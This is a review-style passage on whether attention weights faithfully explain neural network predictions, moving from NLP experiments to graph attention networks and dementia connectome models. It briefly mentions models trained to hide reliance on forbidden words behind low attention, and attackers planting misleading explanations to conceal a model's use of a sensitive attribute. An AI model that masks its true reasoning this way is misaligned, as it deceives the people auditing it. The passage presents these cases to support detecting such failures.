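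Researchers who already store each person's weights could report how often each region ranks in the top ten, separately for patients and healthy people. If attention were random, each of 90 regions would rank there in about 11 per cent of people. Finding the hippocampus in the top ten for 60 per cent of patients and 15 per cent of healthy people would be far more informative than finding it ranked second in the averaged weights.

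## Experiments on attention as explanation in language models

Brain researchers adopted attention from natural language processing (NLP), where models learn from text, along with the practice of reading attention weights as importance scores. In 2019, NLP researchers began to test whether the weights show importance. They used film reviews and hospital notes instead of connectomes, but the attention layers work in much the same way.

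The models in these experiments mostly have three parts. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The usual encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs through the text once forwards and once backwards, so each hidden state also carries information about the other words. An attention layer gives each hidden state h_t a weight α_t, and an output layer computes

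ŷ = σ( θ · Σ_t α_t h_t )

where θ is a learned list of weights and σ turns the result into a probability. In a brain graph, regions take the place of words, and their messages take the place of hidden states.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on seven two-class text tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

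They measured a word's importance by its gradient and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is missing). They compared each ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With the LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on IMDb film reviews, which means the rankings agreed on 72 per cent of word pairs, when chance would give 50. The average was about 0.41 on recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes, but only 0.07 to 0.21 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

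When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.67 on the film reviews and at least 0.75 on the sports posts. Part of this rise follows from how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in the simpler model a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on the word. But the rise also reflects the LSTM's mixing of information across words. Its hidden state at the position of "waste" contains information from the rest of the review, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. In brain networks that use connection profiles as features, the inputs are already mixed before the model processes them.

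Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights change the prediction by shuffling each text's weights 100 times and recording the median change in output. In many texts where one word had a large weight, shuffling made almost no difference. They then searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the largest original weight was on "waste" and the largest alternative weight was on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times.

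The three-region brain from the section on graph convolution and attention shows why alternative attention weights are easy to find. Weights of 0.665 on the hippocampus, 0.245 on the visual region and 0.090 on the posterior cingulate gave a new value of 0.60. Weights of 0, 0.067 and 0.933 also give 0.60, so the prediction would be the same even though the hippocampus goes from having the largest weight to having none. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.46. When a single attention layer feeds a two-class classifier, the alternative weights only have to sum to 1 and produce the same score. With 200 regions, the weights can change in 198 independent directions, as long as no weight becomes negative.

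The diabetes notes were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found no very different weights as alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes strongly indicate diabetes. Connectomes are probably closer to the film reviews, because many regions carry overlapping information.

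### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test: whether attention weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that enter the attention layer, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero in trained models, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. The rescaling kept the weighted average of the hidden states from shrinking towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. Their datasets were questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted by topic, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating, with five or ten classes each.

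Erasing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random item, so attention carries some information about importance. But the changes were often tiny. In models with attention over sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 per cent of texts, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the prediction.

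They then erased items one at a time until the predicted class changed, which they called a "decision flip". An order that ranks importance well should need few erasures. They compared attention order with random order, with the order given by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and with the order given by the product of gradient and weight. Attention beat random order but usually lost to the gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Some models that attended over hundreds of words needed a large fraction of them erased under any order, so erasing only the few words a heatmap would highlight was not enough to change the decision.

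With the encoder removed, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients did. The encoder's mixing of information across items before the attention layer therefore explains much of the mismatch in both 2019 papers. Serrano and Smith studied only text classification and the final attention layer, and they warned that multi-headed and dot-product attention, both of which brain transformers use, might behave differently.

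### What a fair alternative would have to be

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights after training, separately for each text. A real network computes its weights from a formula whose parameters are the same for every text, so Jain and Wallace had not found a model that would produce the alternative weights. The same objection applies to a graph attention network. Training can move weight away from the hippocampus in one patient only by changing the matrix W or the vector **a**, which changes the weights in every other patient too.

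They also argued that researchers offer attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the model still used one of them, and the others do not make that explanation false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four checks and ran them on six of the original two-class datasets. For the first, they set all attention weights equal, froze them and retrained. The F1 score fell by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, so they dropped both, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Han and colleagues' results for the Brain Network Transformer, which did not use dementia data, suggest that many brain models might fail this check.

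Next they trained the same model from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but varied widely in the diabetes data for patients without the diagnosis. It is therefore unsurprising that an adversary can find very different weights for those patients.

They then trained a complete adversarial network on each dataset. It had to imitate the original network's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original's:

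loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b is the original network. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much this divergence counts.

For the last check, they removed the LSTM, processed each word separately with a small MLP, and averaged the results using frozen attention weights from another model. If the weights mark informative words, the MLP should do well. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversary at λ = 0.001, as in the MLP check.

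| Dataset | Original network | Equal weights | Adversary | JSD from original | MLP, original's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The IMDb results support Jain and Wallace. Under the stricter rules, a single trained network predicted as well as the original with attention weights almost as different as they could be. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that results like this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. But for the same change in predictions, the attention weights of their trained adversaries could not differ as much from the originals as those found by the text-by-text search, so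 the earlier experiment had exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

The MLP results are the main evidence in attention's favour. On IMDb, the MLP reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original network's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention layer learns something real about which words matter during ordinary training.

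The MLP check shows that the highly weighted words are informative about the label when another model processes them one by one, but it does not show that the LSTM network relied on them. The adversary's weights could also be faithful to the adversary despite their poor result. Its LSTM could have carried the information in "brilliant" over to the hidden state of "and", and its attention layer could then have put the weight on "and". An MLP that receives only the word "and" does not have that information. In the distinction drawn earlier for the precuneus, the MLP check supports the equivalent of a claim about patients rather than a claim about the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore weakened the argument that attention cannot be an explanation, but they did not show that it is a faithful one.

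### Attribution methods as a replacement

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered. Gradient-based and deletion-based methods, known as saliency or attribution methods, are designed to answer that question. They usually follow the whole computation from the input to the predicted class, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way, after the inputs have already mixed. Bastings and Filippova also reject the argument that attention is more convenient, since a gradient takes one line of code and at most one extra pass through the network. Researchers who checked attention against gradients could have reported the gradients instead.

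Two studies give further evidence against reading attention literally. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention weight on a set of forbidden words while still relying on those words. A medical model could likewise rely on a patient's sex or scanner while its attention map shows little weight on either. Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods match words between languages better than attention does in machine translation, the task for which attention was first developed.

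The best defence of attention as an explanation also comes from translation. Vashishth and colleagues, as summarised by Bastings and Filippova, argued that the debate had concentrated on tasks where attention hardly matters. Random attention weights barely hurt text classification, but equal weights badly damage a translation model. Diagnosing dementia from a connectome resembles text classification, with one input and one label, so the discouraging results from text classification are more relevant here.

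Bastings and Filippova still think attention is worth studying as a part of the network and may be useful for other purposes. They also list problems with saliency. Deleting an input can produce an example unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the example is strange. Some methods are also unreliable. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts a 2018 experiment on image classifiers in which researchers scrambled the networks' weights or trained them on random labels. Only two of the tested saliency methods fully passed, and most of the others produced similar-looking maps whether or not the network had learned anything. Brain researchers who replace an attention map with a gradient map therefore get a method designed to show which inputs drove a prediction, but its result may still be wrong.

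### When the yardsticks disagree

Jain and Wallace took attention's low correlation with gradients as evidence against using it as an explanation. That makes sense only if attribution methods agree with each other. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods on five text datasets. They used an LSTM model like Jain and Wallace's and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. They trained each model on each dataset with three different seeds, explained 500 test examples per trained model, and averaged Kendall's τ. Because DistilBERT has several layers of attention, they used attention rollout, which combines the layers' weights to estimate how much each input word contributed to the final layer.

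On the two film-review datasets, the average τ for each pair of methods fell in these ranges:

| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with each attribution method | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Attribution methods with each other | 0.44–0.97 | 0.04–0.55 |

For DistilBERT, the only τ values above 0.29 came from two pairs of methods that share an underlying algorithm. Attention was no more of an outlier than the other methods. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating attention by its agreement with attribution methods. They add that methods can agree in practice despite a low τ. In one example, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01 because they ranked the less important words differently.

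Their own LSTM results limit this conclusion. For LSTMs, the attribution methods agreed with each other fairly well but attention agreed with none of them, as Jain and Wallace had reported. Agreement between methods is a poor way to judge explanations of transformers, and it was weak for LSTMs too on the sentence-pair tasks, but Jain and Wallace's finding still holds in the setting where they made it.

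Neely and colleagues recommend using diagnostic tests, trying several explanation methods, and having people judge whether the results match human intuition. For dementia, judging explanations by intuition would recreate the problem of matching maps to the literature.

*Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, lists several proposals from other researchers for making attention a better explanation, including training it with guidance, making it sparse, and taking the size of each message into account. In the three-region brain, multiplying each weight by its message gives 0.067 for the hippocampus, 0.49 for the visual region and 0.045 for the posterior cingulate. The visual region accounts for 81 per cent of the total, although the hippocampus has the highest attention weight.

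### The comparison in mathematics

A 2022 survey by Bibal and colleagues concluded that whether attention works as an explanation depends heavily on the task, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024). For grammatical tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, attention in the language model BERT can be informative. Lopardo and colleagues objected that neither side of the debate had a solid theoretical basis, since the main papers rested on experiments. They analysed a transformer small enough to write out in full, with one multi-head attention layer followed by a linear classifier.

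Why attention and gradients differ is visible in a single head of that model. Let e_t be the input vector of word t, v_t = W_V e_t its message, and w the classifier's weights. The score that the classifier would give this message alone is s_t = w · v_t, and the output is f = Σ_t α_t s_t. With the query q held fixed, the gradient for word t is

∂f/∂e_t = α_t · [ W_Vᵀ w + (s_t − f) · W_Kᵀ q / √d ]

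where W_K produces the key and d is its length. The attention weight appears only as a factor in front of the bracket. Inside the bracket, the first term describes how changing the word changes its message. The second describes how it changes the word's own weight, which matters more when the word's score is far from the average. Two words with equal attention can therefore have very different gradients. The gradient and the score s_t also have signs, which attention weights lack.

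Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentiment classifier. Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only averaging the attention heads or taking their maximum ranked "popular" highest. Only LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and gradient times input showed any words as counting against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova, but note that attribution methods have flaws too. The analysis covers only one layer, the simplest case.

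They also cite theoretical work in which a transformer can come close to its best possible loss with uniform attention, because its other parts compensate. The same may be true of HOI-Brain, whose attention was nearly uniform, and a uniform-attention baseline would test that.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have moved to models that generate text, and the results have mostly gone against reading attention as importance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of function words and punctuation while the models were running. They tested four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The change raised the average attention weight at those positions by 16 to 24 per cent, but GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model behaved as before,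 the larger LLaMA possibly got worse, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the fourth model. Replacing such words in the text, however, did change predictions in some models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the words matter through the content of their hidden states, not through the attention they receive.

This experiment partly avoids the main objection to Jain and Wallace, because the researchers applied the same rule to every text. It is still a mild test, since a rise of 16 per cent took the average weight in one model only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The researchers also confirmed the rise only for words five positions back, whereas the behaviour that did not change involved words 40 to 90 positions back. Each LLaMA result comes from two seeds.

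*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a particular word. Where the pull towards the word was strong, attention at the moment of decision did not distinguish cases where the model complied from cases where it used the word. The forbidden word in the instruction received a 0.012 share of attention when the model complied and 0.011 when it did not, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a routing signal, meaning that it shows where information could flow from but not what the model did with it.

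Applied papers now often cite both sides of the debate and continue to use attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts which laws apply to a legal case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention offers an explanation, then removes the sentences with the highest attention scores and checks whether the predictions change. This test is a reasonable standard for dementia papers. Researchers have not agreed that attention is useless as an explanation, but they can no longer present the weights as importance scores without testing them on the model in question.

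### What "explanation" has to mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides meaning different things by "explanation". Attention weights record exactly how one layer mixed its inputs, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call partial transparency. They also accept a looser kind of explanation, a plausible story that need not be faithful and that only human judges can assess. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the output, and for that purpose it is a serious problem that very different weights can give the same output.

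Rizzo and colleagues distinguish evidence from interpretation, which suits biomedical work. Attention weights are evidence, numbers produced by the model. The claim that a weight shows how important a region was is an interpretation, and it needs testing like any hypothesis. They consider this interpretation disproved, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that it fails too often to be assumed true.

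*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about models that explain their answers in words, offers the more practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For a dementia model, seeing the importance map should help someone predict how the model's output probability would change if the precuneus lost half its connection strength.

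Most brain papers claim that attention explains a prediction in the stricter sense, by showing what the model relies on. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tied attention scores to discriminative power. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of plausible explanations does not cover such claims, and their adversarial networks are evidence against them.

### What counts as the right answer

Even researchers who want faithfulness in the strict sense disagree about how to measure it. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, Serrano and Smith counted decision flips, and Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the weights to an MLP. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such tests as proxies with different assumptions, whose results can vary with the task and the model, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. The same attention map could pass Wiegreffe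 and Pinter's test and fail Serrano and Smith's, even if both experiments were done correctly.

Interventions have the best claim to be the reference for judging importance scores, because they measure what the model does. But they can mislead if they create inputs the model never learned to handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those interventions. A connectome model trained only on complete brains would fail the second condition if researchers tested it by setting a region's connections to zero. Randomly masking regions during training would be one way to meet it.

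The other option is to build data in which the correct ranking is known in advance, which it is not for real scans. Neely and colleagues planned to do this next, using artificial examples designed to have a single right answer.

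## What theory and planted-answer graphs show about attention

Two kinds of work avoid the dispute over which measure to use. One analyses the attention formula itself, so its results hold for every trained network that uses it. The other tests explanations on artificial graphs where the right answer is known.

### Weights that the output does not fix

In the three-region brain, the hippocampus, the visual region and the posterior cingulate send messages of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5, with attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The hippocampus contributes only 0.067 of the resulting 0.60, and the visual region contributes 0.49. As the previous section showed, weights of 0, 0.067 and 0.933 also give 0.60. To keep the output at 0.60 and the sum of the weights at 1, the three weights must change in fixed proportions. For every 1.5 units the hippocampus loses, the visual region loses 0.4 and the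 posterior cingulate gains 1.9, and the same proportions apply in reverse. Since no weight can be negative, the hippocampus can have any weight from 0 to 0.74 without changing the prediction, as long as the other two weights adjust to match.

The freedom disappears if the messages contain more information. Suppose each message had a second number, 1 for the hippocampus and 0 for the other two regions. The second number of the output would then equal the hippocampus's weight, and only the original weights would reproduce both numbers.

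Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out the general condition. Put the messages of n regions into a table T, one row per region, and let r be the number of independent directions among the rows. A change in one region's weights is invisible if it sums to zero and gives zero when multiplied by T. The number of independent changes of this kind is at least

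n − r − 1

whenever this is positive. Since r cannot exceed the length of a message, weights are not unique once a region attends to more regions than its messages have numbers, plus one. Brunner and colleagues also showed that the requirement for positive weights rarely helps. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in an invisible direction keeps them there. The exception is a region that puts nearly all its weight on one sender.

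Transformers usually split their features among the heads. With 200 features and four heads, each message has 50 numbers, so in a 200-region brain every region's weights can move in at least 149 directions without changing the output. Redundancy between connection profiles, which Han and colleagues measured, adds many more directions in which the output would barely change. A GAT on a thresholded graph can have a similar problem. A region with ten neighbours has only 11 weights, which messages of 64 numbers can determine uniquely, but thresholding keeps the most strongly correlated neighbours, whose profiles tend to resemble each other. If two neighbours send nearly identical messages, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the output.

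Brunner and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the attention that affects the output, which they call effective attention. For the posterior cingulate, effective attention is 0.014 for the hippocampus, 0.282 for the visual region and 0.071 for itself, whether computed from the original weights or from 0, 0.067 and 0.933. When they applied the method to BERT, a language model whose heads use messages of 64 numbers, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaked on a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. A brain region could likewise receive high attention without influencing the prediction.

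However, effective attention is harder to read as an importance score. The three values above sum to 0.37 instead of 1, and with longer messages some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises the method for this. Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged the point but thought the signs might carry useful information.

### Which of the alternatives a network can reach

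A network computes its attention weights from a scoring formula, so it cannot produce every possible weighting. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) showed in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many of the alternative weightings that would give the same output. A transformer's raw scores are products of queries and keys, so the score table cannot have more independent rows than a key has numbers. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative weightings per review that left the output unchanged. Each needed a score table with as many independent rows as the review had tokens, but the model's keys had only 64 numbers, so the model could not have produced any of them.

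This result is weaker than it looks, because they generated each row of the alternatives randomly and independently, which makes a table with few independent rows very unlikely. They do not claim that attention is unique, and they still consider ordinary weights unfit for interpretation. They propose giving each head longer messages, of 512 numbers, and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them. This raised accuracy on the film reviews from 80.3 to 87.7 per cent with keys of 64 numbers, but it kept the weights unique only up to about 380 tokens. They attribute this limit to overlap between the representations of words with related meanings. Connection profiles overlap too, so longer messages alone may not make a brain model's attention unique.

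An original GAT is much more restrictive because it scores each message with a linear function of that message, followed by LeakyReLU. The posterior cingulate's message of 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 2.0, so its weight must lie between the other two weights. Neither weighting in the example does this, so both would need a transformer-style head with separate keys and values. If the raw scores are all on the same side of zero, only one set of GAT weights can produce an output of 0.60 from these messages, about 0.44 for the message of 0.1, 0.37 for 0.5 and 0.19 for 2.0.

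The same is true for longer messages. Suppose α and α′ are two weightings that a GAT can reach with the same matrix W. Their logarithms then differ by a linear function of the messages plus a constant. If they also give the same output, it follows that

Σ_j (α′_j − α_j)(ln α′_j − ln α_j) = 0

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero and the two weightings are identical. But training also changes W, which changes the messages, so two GATs trained from different seeds can reach the same diagnosis with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversarially trained models to raise the same network-level objection for language models.

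### What graphs add to the problem

In a graph network, the softmax runs separately for each receiving region, so weights from different rows of an attention map are shares of different totals. Rescaling for the number of neighbours partly corrects for this, but the receiving region's effect on the diagnosis also matters. In the worked example, the readout averaged the three regions' values, so the hippocampus's contribution of 0.067 to the posterior cingulate adds 0.022 to the whole-brain value of 0.60, about 4 per cent, despite an attention weight of 0.665. A readout that gave some regions more weight, as the Brain Network Transformer's clusters can, would change this figure without changing any attention weight.

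Residual connections cause a different problem because they let a region's own input bypass attention. Suppose the posterior cingulate's own input is 2.4 and the attention step adds 0.60. Four fifths of the 3.0 total would bypass attention, and an attention map would explain only the remaining fifth. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the Brain Network Transformer works much like this.

In a network with two attention layers, a signal can travel from the hippocampus to the precuneus in the first layer and on to the posterior cingulate in the second. Its share of the final value is the product of the two attention weights, so a first-layer weight of 0.9 and a second-layer weight of 0.1 give a share of 0.09. The usual way to make a brain map is to average the two layers' attention tables, which ignores these products.

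### One ranking for every region

In the original GAT, a receiver adds the same constant to every sender's score, so all receivers rank their shared neighbours identically. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved this in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* and called it static attention. Under dynamic attention, the parameters can be set so that each receiver gives its highest score to any sender we choose for it.

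The receiver can change only how much the weights differ. Suppose the senders' parts of the score are 2 for the hippocampus, 1 for a visual region and 0 for the precuneus. A receiver whose own part is 1 has raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A receiver whose own part is −4 has raw scores of −2, −3 and −4. LeakyReLU shrinks these to −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, which give weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The order is the same, but the second receiver's weights are much closer together.

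Brody and colleagues tested how much this matters with a puzzle called DictionaryLookup. Each graph has k key nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and k query nodes, which carry only a letter. The network has to give each query node the number of the key with the same letter, so every query needs a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data for any k. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did badly on new graphs.

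Their fix, GATv2, puts the nonlinearity between the matrix W and the learned vector **a**, which collapse into a single linear step in the original GAT. This makes them a small two-layer network that can approximate any scoring rule. GATv2 solved DictionaryLookup perfectly with one head, even with 100 keys, and beat the original GAT on all 12 standard benchmarks they tried.

Each head of a GAT ranks regions in one fixed order, so a head-averaged map from a fully connected brain graph blends a few global rankings. Such a map can reasonably show that the hippocampus scores highly overall, but it is poor evidence that the posterior cingulate has a special relationship with the hippocampus. A dementia study that interprets attention between particular pairs of regions therefore needs to state whether it used GAT or GATv2. GATv2 removes the fixed order, but its more flexible scoring probably also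 allows more of the different attention weightings that produce the same output.

### Following attention through the layers

Shin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, developed a way to account for paths. They draw the calculation for one node as a tree. The node is at the root, its neighbours and the node itself are one level down, and their neighbours are below them. The same link can appear in several places in the tree. Their method, GATT, finds every appearance of a link, multiplies its attention weight by all the weights between it and the root, and adds up the results. For a two-layer network, the importance of the link from i to j for target node v is

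φ = A²_vj · A¹_ji + (A²_ji if j = v)

where A¹ and A² are the attention tables of the first and second layers. In Shin and colleagues' example, a neighbour sends its features straight to the target in the second layer with a weight of 0.25. It also sends them in the first layer with a weight of 0.9, and the target then passes them to itself with a weight of 0.25. The link's importance is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the layers would give 0.575, which is not far off. The difference is larger for a link two steps away. If its weight is 0.9 in both layers, averaging gives 0.9, but the second-layer weight never reaches the target. Only the first-layer weight counts, and after the final step of 0.25 the importance is 0.225.

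Shin and colleagues first tested faithfulness on seven real networks, including several that link scientific papers by citation. They picked 100 nodes in each, set one link's raw attention score to zero at a time, and recorded the drop in the network's confidence. They then correlated these drops with the importance scores. Three of the two-layer results give the range:

| Network | GATT | Averaged attention | Random scores |
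|---|---|---|---|
| GAT on Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GAT on Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GATv2 on Cora | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For the original GAT, the improvement is large, which suggests that much of attention's poor reputation in graph networks comes from averaging. For GATv2, both methods did badly, though GATT remained ahead. The test may be part of the reason, because setting a raw score to zero lowers the link's weight if the score was positive but raises it if the score was negative. The test also judges attention-based scores by changing attention, so it favours methods that track attention over methods that track the content of the messages.

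They then used two artificial datasets with a known answer. BA-Shapes attaches 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the right explanation is the links of the house. In Infection, some nodes are infected, and the right explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. Here the AUROC is the probability that a link from the right answer outranks a link from outside it. These are the results for three-layer networks:

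| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Averaged attention | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |

For GATv2 on the Infection task, averaged attention did slightly worse than guessing, but the same weights scored 0.863 when Shin and colleagues combined them along paths with GATT. The weights therefore contained information about the planted answer that averaging lost. Another explainer, FastDnX, beat GATT on BA-Shapes, where it scored 0.992 with both networks, but it scored only 0.657 and 0.506 on Infection. The ranking of explanation methods thus depends heavily on the planted pattern.

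The path calculation takes almost no computation, and dementia researchers who use multi-layer GATs have little reason to keep averaging. But it does not solve the first problem in this section. In a one-layer network, GATT's score is the attention weight, so it would rank the hippocampus first in the three-region brain, with 0.665, despite its tiny message. Shin and colleagues also leave graph transformers aside, and their main experiments concern predictions about single nodes. A brain model predicts one label for the whole graph, so every region is a target and the scores must be summed over all regions, weighted by the readout.

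### Perfect accuracy, different explanations

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tested the stability of GNNExplainer, which does not use attention weights, on an easy problem. The study generated graphs of 300 nodes using two standard models. Erdős–Rényi graphs place links at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs. Each node's four features were its degree (number of links), its neighbours' average degree, how many of its neighbours link to each other, and its core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a group whose members all have at least k links within the group.

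The researchers trained GCNs, GATs and graph isomorphism networks with one to four layers. Every model classified the graphs with 100 per cent accuracy, but GNNExplainer's scores for the four features changed with the architecture, number of layers, size of the hidden features and random seed. Only the low score for links among neighbours was stable. They repeated the test on rewired versions of four real networks, including US airports and human protein interactions. Accuracy was again perfect, and the scores varied even more.

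Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also criticize GNNExplainer because it often did not rank degree as the top feature, although degree distribution is the textbook difference between the two types of graph. This part of the criticism is less convincing, because a network could separate the two types by core number alone. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, as their settings suggest, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. If the network used core number, an explanation that ranked it first would be faithful. A known difference between the graphs is not necessarily the one the model uses, and the same confusion arises when dementia researchers check a map against anatomy.

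The effect of the seed is harder to dismiss. It has two possible causes, which may act together. The retrained network may really rely on other features, or GNNExplainer's search may settle on a different mask, which would make the explanation unreliable. Running GNNExplainer several times on one frozen network would distinguish the two. Dementia researchers need to know which applies, because averaging several runs on the same network helps only with the second.

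Explanation methods also disagree when the model is perfect, depending on how the planted signal is organised. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, study gene networks in breast cancer, but began with four artificial signals: a single gene that determines the label, a hub with its neighbours, a pathway of genes that rise together, and a cascade in which the rise grows from step to step. They measured the share of total importance that each method gave to the true genes:

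| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A fourth method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the prediction back through the network layer by layer, scored about the same as integrated gradients. The order reversed for the single gene, where plain gradients ranked the true gene first every time, GNNExplainer did so in 90 per cent of cases, and integrated gradients in 70 per cent. Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer finds a subset of the pathway large enough to preserve the prediction, which is what it is optimised to do. A researcher looking for every affected region needs a different method. Nobody knows whether dementia's effect on a connectome looks more like a hub or a cascade, so a dementia researcher cannot confidently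 use this table to choose a method.

### Networks built to explain themselves

In some graph networks, one component scores the links and a second classifies the graph from the high-scoring links, which serve as the explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several such models and found limitations in both the models and the faithfulness measures, even though a classifier that sees only the explanation would seem to guarantee faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) then showed that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

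The most serious result so far is in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), which proves that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach the label. In a brain model, for example, the first component sees the whole connectome and could detect a change in the hippocampus. It could then pass on a visual connection for patients and a motor connection for healthy people, and the second component would only have to learn which connection stands for which diagnosis. The published map would show a visual connection for every patient, although the prediction depended on the hippocampus. Training could reinforce this code because it produces the correct label.

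Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can arise in ordinary training, and that an attacker can plant them to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. They also introduced a faithfulness measure that reliably flags these explanations, which most other measures can miss. Zhou and colleagues' dementia model and EEG-SeeGraph need the same check because both filter the graph with learned scores.

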